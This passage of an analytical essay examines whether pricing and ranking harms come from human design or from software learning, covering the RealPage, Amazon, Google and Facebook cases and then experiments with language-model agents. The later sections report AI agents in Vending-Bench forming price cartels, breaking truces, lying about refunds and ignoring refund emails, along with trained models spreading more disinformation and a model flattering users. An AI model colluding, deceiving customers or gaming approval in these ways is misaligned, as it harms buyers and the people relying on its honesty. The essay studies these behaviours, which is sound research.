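The complaint also describes a separate price-matching program, which the FTC says was the idea of Jeff Wilke, the former head of Amazon's consumer business. GeekWire quotes the FTC as alleging that the program never changed a price first and copied rivals' price cuts and increases to the penny. A rival that offered a discount would therefore earn less on each sale without winning customers from Amazon. The FTC says Wilke's stated aim was to avoid a "perfectly competitive market".

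This is the matching rule from Brown and MacKay's theory, which can raise prices to the cartel level without any learning by the software. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn that undercutting would be unprofitable. An executive who already understood this could quickly have the rule written into the software.

According to the law firm BCLP, the judge allowed the claim about price matching to proceed, holding that the complaint plausibly alleges illegal monopolization. A judge assumes the allegations are true when making such a ruling, so the ruling does not establish that they are. As of 2025, the trial was scheduled for February 2027.

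### What RealPage's staff added to the model

The complaint against RealPage contains much more detail about how the software works. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), mainly concerns YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). About 3 million flats were in buildings that used one of these programs.

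Part of AIRM consists of models that RealPage trained on millions of leases and applications, including confidential records from competing landlords, and retrained three or four times a year. The models forecast how many flats would fall vacant and how many people would apply. Nearly all clients shared the same learned parameters, so competing buildings tended to react to a change in the market in the same way. To decide how far to move a rent, the software also used competitors' records to estimate how demand would respond.

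RealPage's staff then added rules, called guardrails, that could override the result. One, a hard floor, stopped the software from recommending a rent below roughly the lowest among a building's competitors, although it could recommend one above the highest. Another, "revenue protection", applied when the software predicted that a landlord would miss its occupancy target. The software then lowered the target instead of cutting the rent further, and looked for the rent that would earn the most from fewer tenants.

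Suppose a landlord has 20 empty flats and could fill all of them at $1,300 a month, for a total of $26,000, or 16 of them at $1,450, for $23,200. If $1,450 is the lowest competing rent, the floor rules out the better choice and costs the landlord $2,800 a month. But if the neighbours' software also prevents lower rents, fewer tenants leave for cheaper buildings, and the landlord might fill 19 flats at $1,450 and take in $27,550. Landlords who all follow a rule like this can therefore make money from it even if it would lose money for one acting alone.

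According to the complaint, a landlord told RealPage in June 2023 that "something in your model is broken" because rents were not falling much even though the landlord had many empty flats in the busy summer season. A RealPage data scientist explained elsewhere that "the model really wants to reduce rent" but that revenue protection prevented it.

That remark is the most informative evidence in the case about who devised the strategy. In the situation it describes, the system's calculation of the best rent favoured competing, but a rule that people had written prevented this. The usual worry is the reverse, that a program finds a harmful strategy and its designers fail to notice. The evidence is a single sentence chosen by opposing lawyers, and a landlord might have other reasons to resist a rent cut, since a low rent usually lasts for a year. But several other features were also biased against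 lower rents. A rule called the governor accepted a new rent when the software calculated that it would increase revenue, and otherwise tended to keep the recent average rent. Another adjustment, for lease end dates, could only raise rents.

RealPage could also influence the software's recommendations by choosing its data. One client asked why the software was comparing its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were suitable competitors within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant buildings, the client's building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for the software to recommend rent increases.

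The guardrails cannot explain all of the evidence from rents. Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination among users of LRO, a competing product that RealPage had bought. The Justice Department attributes the guardrails only to YieldStar and AIRM, and LRO relied on competitors' rents that landlords entered by hand. Something else must have produced the LRO result, perhaps contact between landlords, a statistical error, or costs the researchers could not measure.

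### What the settlement removes

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how the settlement deals with each feature.

| Feature | Alleged effect | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Rents could go above the competitors' range but not below it | Limits must be the same in both directions, and each landlord sets them |
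| Revenue protection | The software aimed for fewer tenants when demand was weak | RealPage may not artificially lower the target |
| Sold-out mode | When a type of flat reached its target occupancy, the recommended rent rose to the highest among competitors | The software may not use competitors' data for this |
| Automatic acceptance | Recommended rents took effect without a manager's review | Each landlord must choose its own settings |

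The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions, such as using old records from another metropolitan area for a building with too little history. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if the records are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. An outside monitor will check compliance for at least the first three years.

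These terms deal well with coordination that people designed, but they would do less to stop software from learning to coordinate. RealPage's programs may still use rents that landlords advertise publicly. Calvano and colleagues' programs reached high prices using only visible prices, and Douglas and colleagues' programs did so without them. RealPage's customers will also keep sharing models, so their rents may still change in similar ways. Whether this matters depends on how much of the original effect came from the guardrails and the fresh data, and nobody has measured the two separately.

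RealPage denies wrongdoing and says the settlement includes no penalties or findings against it. It also says it had already been making most of the changes for more than a year, and one of its lawyers argues that its use of pooled data lowered rents. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026.

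Renters had brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 landlords. A court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The judge found the terms fair to the renters but did not find that the landlords had fixed rents.

Some government claims were still open. In July 2026, a court ruled that four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In September, a group of states in the North Carolina case was arguing that the federal settlement had not ended their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A trial in any of these cases could produce the first findings about how the software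 affected rents.

### Google's changes to advertisers' bids

Google has admitted part of what Texas and other states allege about its advertising auctions. In a court filing described in Fox Business' *Google's secret 'Project Bernanke' revealed in Texas antitrust case*, Google said that Project Bernanke used data on past bids to adjust its clients' bids. The adjustments helped those clients win auctions that clients of rival buying tools would otherwise have won. Google also accepted as accurate a 2013 internal presentation that forecast the project would bring in $230 million that year.

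The states' account of where the money came from is still an allegation. According to AdExchanger's summary, Google used a version called Global Bernanke to pay publishers based on a low bid and charge advertisers based on a higher one, then kept the difference or used it to raise a client's bid in a later auction. Suppose an advertiser pays $8 and the publisher receives $5, leaving $3. In the next auction, a Google client bids $6 and a rival tool's client bids $7. Google can use $1.50 of the $3 to raise its client's bid to $7.50, so its client wins.

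The bidding agencies that Decarolis and colleagues studied could also profit from representing several bidders at once, but they had no control over the auction. Google ran both the exchange and the buying tool, and according to AdExchanger, it used Global Bernanke only on that exchange, where it could see all the bids.

An internal document released by the Justice Department shows how Google measured the effects of a related program, Project Poirot. Poirot lowered some advertisers' bids on outside exchanges that Google believed had departed from second-price rules. Lower bids can benefit advertisers in first-price auctions, but they also moved spending to Google's own exchange. For one proposed version, staff forecast that spending through the tool would fall by 14.4% on outside exchanges and rise by 7.29% on Google's own services. Total spending would fall by 1.26%, but Google's net revenue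 would rise by 3.39%, or $41 million a year, presumably because Google keeps a larger share of spending on its own exchange.

The same document shows how hard it is to forecast results when competitors can react. The original version of Poirot had been twice as powerful, but the expected drop in total revenue never appeared because the outside exchanges changed their pricing in response. Google's experiments had measured the effect on exchanges that had not yet reacted. Staff expected the same to happen again and went ahead with the forecast anyway, which suggests that they treated their rivals' reactions as something to adjust for later. Narayanan and Kapoor's critics would expect this of a capable optimizer.

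In a separate case brought by the Justice Department, a federal judge in Virginia ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two advertising technology markets. The ruling rested mainly on Google's tying its ad exchange to its software for publishers, so it does not establish that Bernanke was illegal.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking weights

Amazon, RealPage and Google wanted the results their programs were built to produce, but Facebook's documents describe a result that many of its staff did not want. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research, and the Wall Street Journal began publishing reports on them in September 2021.

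In 2018 Facebook started ranking posts by what it called meaningful social interactions. The company said it wanted to strengthen ties between friends, and internal documents also show concern that people were commenting and posting less. The Journal reported a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30. Under that system, a holiday photo with 100 likes would score 100, while a political post with 10 likes, 8 angry reactions and 4 substantial comments would score 170.

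Facebook's researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Publishers and political parties had adapted their posts to the new ranking. One party in Poland told the company that it had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to about 80% negative. This is adversarial Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The program could reward outrage just by predicting comments accurately, without discovering that anger was useful.

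The company responded only partially. In the spring of 2020 it stopped giving extra weight to posts about politics and health that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal account of a meeting about the proposal, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the interactions metric. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to deal with this.

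The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Company researchers found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall. Similarly, in the feed experiments, less hostile rankings did not always reduce the attention users gave the platform. In the example above, however, the political post would still score 130 and outrank the photo, because most of its points came from comments.

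Haugen's documents are better evidence of what Facebook's staff believed than of how the ranking affected society. A researcher's memo can be mistaken, and Facebook accused the Journal of mischaracterizing its work. But the documents do show that people inside the company had identified an unwanted effect, and that its leaders weighed a remedy against its effect on the metric that had caused the problem.

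### Fuel retailers in California

A lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 accuses fuel retailers that use Kalibrate's pricing software. It raises the question of who devised the strategies behind petrol prices. The case is at an early stage, and its allegations do not yet establish whether the software raised prices or how.

It could eventually supply direct evidence of how the software worked, which the German study lacked. A retailer's settings would show whether someone had entered a matching rule. If nobody had, successive versions of the program and its records of past prices could show whether its response to a rival's price cut changed as it gathered data.

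### Where the strategies came from

People designed most of the strategies in these documents. According to the FTC, Amazon's staff chose to raise prices where rivals would follow and to copy rivals' discounts, while software picked the products and carried out the changes. RealPage's employees wrote the guardrails, and Google's engineers devised Bernanke and Poirot. The programs estimated the quantities these strategies needed, such as how likely a rival was to follow or how much to add to a bid.

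In other cases, people noticed something profitable in a system's results and kept it. Facebook's ranking is the clearest example. Its researchers found that the system rewarded anger, which the company had not set out to do, and the company kept much of the system after they described the effect. RealPage may be another example. One landlord told the company that it had raised its rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting YieldStar and had "brought the rest of the Comps rents up with us". A RealPage executive called this a great case study. The company saw the effect on neighbouring buildings as a reason to recommend the product, whether or not anyone had planned it.

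None of the documents shows a program learning a harmful strategy that nobody had asked for or noticed. The closest candidate is a 2023 exchange about AIRM, in which a landlord complained that the software was recommending higher rents even though the landlord's building had too many empty flats and competitors were cutting prices. A senior RealPage executive replied that the model predicted little difference in demand between the current rent and the recommended one. If that estimate was wrong because competing buildings' rents had moved together in the data, the program would have learned to overcharge through the kind of error that misleads Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers. But the estimate could have been right, or a guardrail could have caused the recommendation, and the complaint does not contain the figures needed to tell.

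A defender of the messiness argument could object that strategies devised by people are not evidence about machine optimization. An executive who decides to match every discount has found the strategy, and the computer only applies it. The usual reply is that the firm and its algorithm optimize together, so it matters little to tenants whether a person or a program devised the strategy.

The reply is right about the harm, but a profitable scheme is evidence about machines only to the extent that they added something to it. The railway cartel that Porter studied kept prices high in the 1880s without any software. In the recent cases, software mostly added scale. Amazon's shop lists about a billion items, and no team of people could predict for each one whether rivals would follow a price rise. RealPage produced new recommendations every night for buildings across the country. This is evidence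 that software can perform well in messy markets when people supply the plan, but not that it would have found the plan itself. The data scientist's remark about AIRM suggests that in one case the software was moving toward a different strategy.

Facebook's case is harder for the defender to dismiss. A metric, an accurate predictor and outsiders who adapted to both together produced the unwanted strategy. This happened despite the noise in billions of users' reactions, and no one had to plan far ahead.

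### Why learned strategies rarely reach court

Court records are a biased sample of what pricing software does. American law against price-fixing requires an agreement, so sellers whose programs separately learn to keep prices high may have broken no law, which would leave no grounds to sue them. Lawyers also look for evidence of intent, which people who design a scheme usually leave in the emails and presentations they use to explain it to colleagues. When a program learns a scheme, the record is a table of numbers, and the company's staff may never realize what those numbers do.

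The bias could be large. Suppose that half of the strategies are designed and half are learned, but that 20% of the designed ones end up in court records and only 1% of the learned ones do. About 95% of the recorded strategies would then be designed. If five strategies were recorded, all five would be designed 78% of the time, compared with 3% if both kinds were equally likely to be recorded. The lack of a documented learned strategy is therefore only weak evidence that such strategies are rare, and it is no evidence that they are common.

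The RealPage settlement offers one way to look for them, because it lets the Justice Department inspect the company's code and demand documents explaining how the company trains its software and how the software sets prices. With that access, investigators could run the kind of simulated test that Klein and Calvano and colleagues proposed. If the program kept rents high after RealPage had removed the guardrails, the cause would have to be what the program had learned or the data it still used.

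## Tests of language-model agents in business and trading

The programs in the earlier sections mostly choose from a few options, such as 15 prices or a single multiplier for bids. Agents built on language models, the text-producing AI behind products like ChatGPT, have far more freedom. One that runs a shop can invent a competing quote, propose a truce to a rival or leave a refund request unanswered. These agents also usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a record that a Q-learning table doesn't provide. This freedom could help an agent find unintended strategies, or it could just give it more ways to make mistakes.

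### How language models go wrong on long tasks

The best evidence for blundering, and so for the messiness argument, comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

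Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i},$$

where the sums run over all the tasks in a test.

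Suppose the right price for an item is $10. An agent that always charges $12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0%. An agent that charges $8 half the time and $12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Its error is also 4, but its error-incoherence is 100%. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

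The tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each question or repair at least 30 times.

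The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. This could simply reflect difficulty, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had less consistent errors, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy.

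These results support Barak and Edelman's doubts about long plans. Small random errors build up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts at a question reduces the variance, but an agent cannot do this with a payment it has already made to a supplier.

Critics have questioned both the measure and the main result. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that error-incoherence leaves out how large the errors are. A very capable model could make tiny errors, nearly all of them inconsistent, and still be dangerous. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the size comparisons. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that their blog post had been sloppy and clarified what the measure covers, but defended the finding about task length as extremely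 robust. Another commenter noted that randomizing is sometimes the best strategy. A seller that varies its prices so that rivals cannot reliably undercut it would count as highly inconsistent however much it earned.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can support any of them. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model answered them. This is a reasonable objection to the multiple-choice results, but it applies less directly to the software repairs, where longer sequences of actions also led to less consistent results.

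Even if the finding is right, inconsistent errors do not rule out harmful optimization. Suppose a pricing agent's errors have a standard deviation of $1, and it overcharges by 10 cents on average. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 1, so 99% of its squared error is inconsistent. Over 10,000 sales, the overcharging adds up to $1,000, while the random errors, if independent, typically add up to only about $100 in either direction. If many agents worked together and copied whichever mistakes happened to be profitable, the random errors could become consistent across the group.

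The tests also used tasks with clear targets. Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their tests matched what people wanted. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the gap between it and the intended goal will account for most of the error as models improve. Clicks, watch time and quarterly profit all differ from the goals they are meant to represent. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about long plans, but weak evidence about whether agents will find unintended ways to raise a commercial metric.

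### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-seller market where Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs had learned to collude. In each of 300 periods, an agent received its production cost, an upper limit on what customers would pay, up to 100 periods of past results and notes it had written for itself. It could see its rival's past prices but could not send messages.

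The instructions made maximizing the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not invite collusion. One version repeated this goal and included a warning against undermining profitability, while another included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The average price in the last 50 periods was 1.69 with the reminder about undercutting. It was higher with the repeated emphasis on profit, and profits came close to those of a monopolist, which would charge about 1.92.

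In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers earned 43% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. If sellers set prices hourly, 300 periods last less than two weeks. The objection that Q-learning programs take too long to learn to collude therefore does not apply to language models, because their earlier training already gives them the abilities they need.

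It is less clear that the models keep prices high by threatening each other. The agents' notes contained 239 sentences about price wars, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about price wars, its next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but only slightly compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

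The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. When one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by about 0.01 under the profit-focused prompt and by only 0.002 under the other prompt. In a further test, Fish and colleagues told the agents to value early profits more than later ones, which should make retaliation a weaker deterrent, but the average price hardly changed. By contrast, Q-learning programs mostly stopped colluding when future profits counted for little, although Calvano and colleagues reduced the value of future profits much more sharply than a sentence in a prompt would. The language models may have picked up a general reluctance to start price wars from their training, instead of working out in this market that undercutting would cost them money. Fish and colleagues do not settle where the reluctance comes from.

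They also added random changes in demand and warned the agents to expect them. Prices stayed high, but this was a mild test of the messiness argument because, at typical prices in this market, the changes would have moved sales by only 3–4%, and each agent could still see exactly what its rival had charged. In Dou and colleagues' trading simulations, noise prevented punishment strategies by hiding the other trader's actions.

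### Markets that mix different models

Real competitors may use models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) put four sellers in a similar market and gave them cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was switched off or set to its minimum. The instructions were to maximize the firm's cumulative profit over the long run and did not mention coordination. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

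| Sellers | Average price | Share of possible collusive gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers usually drifted to prices so high that they lost customers and earned less than competing sellers would, so their result is not a sign of competition. Four of the Gemini runs failed in a similar way. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in those four runs none lowered its price, which left each firm with less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative arrangement.

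Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets captured 31% of the possible gain on average, compared with 40% for the single-model markets, but chance could easily explain the difference. The market with one seller of each model was much more competitive, but not by a statistically significant amount once the result is corrected for the seven mixed markets Lee tested. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, so a single supplier's model can change how a whole market behaves.

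The high prices depended more on sellers failing to compete than on sellers punishing undercutting. In this market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Yet after the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about a fifth of the time. Many of the undercuts were small, so sellers might have reacted more to a large one. Still, the pattern resembles the "artificial stupidity" in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, where traders profited together because each optimized badly. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high, and it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that set slightly lower prices.

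Researchers have also had language models trade in simulated asset markets. Like human investors, the models tended to sell assets that had gained value, hold those that had lost value and expect recent price trends to continue. Changing the prompt made the resulting price bubbles larger or smaller. These results are better evidence that models reproduce human habits than that they discover new trading strategies.

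### Training on an audience's approval

The pricing agents started with whatever tendencies their developers had given them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win a competition and looked for side effects. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

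The prompts included an instruction to remain truthful, so they did not encourage deception. These results are for the variant that included the comments. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
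| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. The 14% rise amounts to only about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The clearest result is that Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation almost three times as often after training. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

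Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers. GPT-4o judged which content was harmful, and El and Zou repeated its judgements three times. The repeats show that the judgements were stable, but not that training the models again would give the same results. The experiment is moderate evidence that selecting for approval can produce unintended strategies, even when the instructions forbid them. The models did not need to plan to deceive anyone, because selecting for the audience's choice also selected for whatever untruths came with it, as with the misleading headlines in the earlier mathematical example.

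OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

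OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter people. The new version did well on its standard tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the users were real and the model still came to flatter them even though their ratings were noisy. The company cannot say exactly how much the ratings contributed, because it changed several things at once. The quick withdrawal shows that people can notice such a problem when it is visible in ordinary conversations.

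### Simulated shops and price-fixing

Andon Labs, an AI testing company in San Francisco, built a longer and more open-ended test called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating, setting prices and dealing with complaints. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the only score is the final bank balance.

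According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs in February 2026, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By July, Claude Opus 5 was averaging $11,182. The *Hot Mess* results suggest that errors should become more erratic over so many steps. Perhaps they do, but the newer models still perform well over a whole simulated year. The simulated business may be easier to run than a real shop. In an earlier test with a real kiosk and journalists as customers, a Claude agent with $1,000 to spend ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

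In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Their instructions encourage ruthless behaviour more than those in the pricing studies did. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes them as telling the models to maximize profits at all costs. The instructions do not tell the agents to fix prices, but Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination".

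Later models differed in how often they did this. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' post of May 2026, says that several earlier Claude models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and did none of the other things. But in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time, so these results are at best weak evidence of a difference between them.

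OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 made such a deal in the Arena contest of July 2026, as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent a bottle to become the cheapest seller, and its rivals had promised not to match that price. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

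TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 wrote at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

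Barak and Edelman expect plans that depend on how rivals will respond to be fragile. The agents in these contests used such a plan, and the broken truces show that their cartels were unstable, but the plan only had to work for a few days. The prompt explains part of the behaviour, but not the differences between models that received the same prompt. The worst conduct did not earn the most, since Sol beat Opus 5 while refunding far more. The simulated year had no police, courts or lasting reputations, so the contests are better evidence that current models can find these strategies than that they would use them in a real business.
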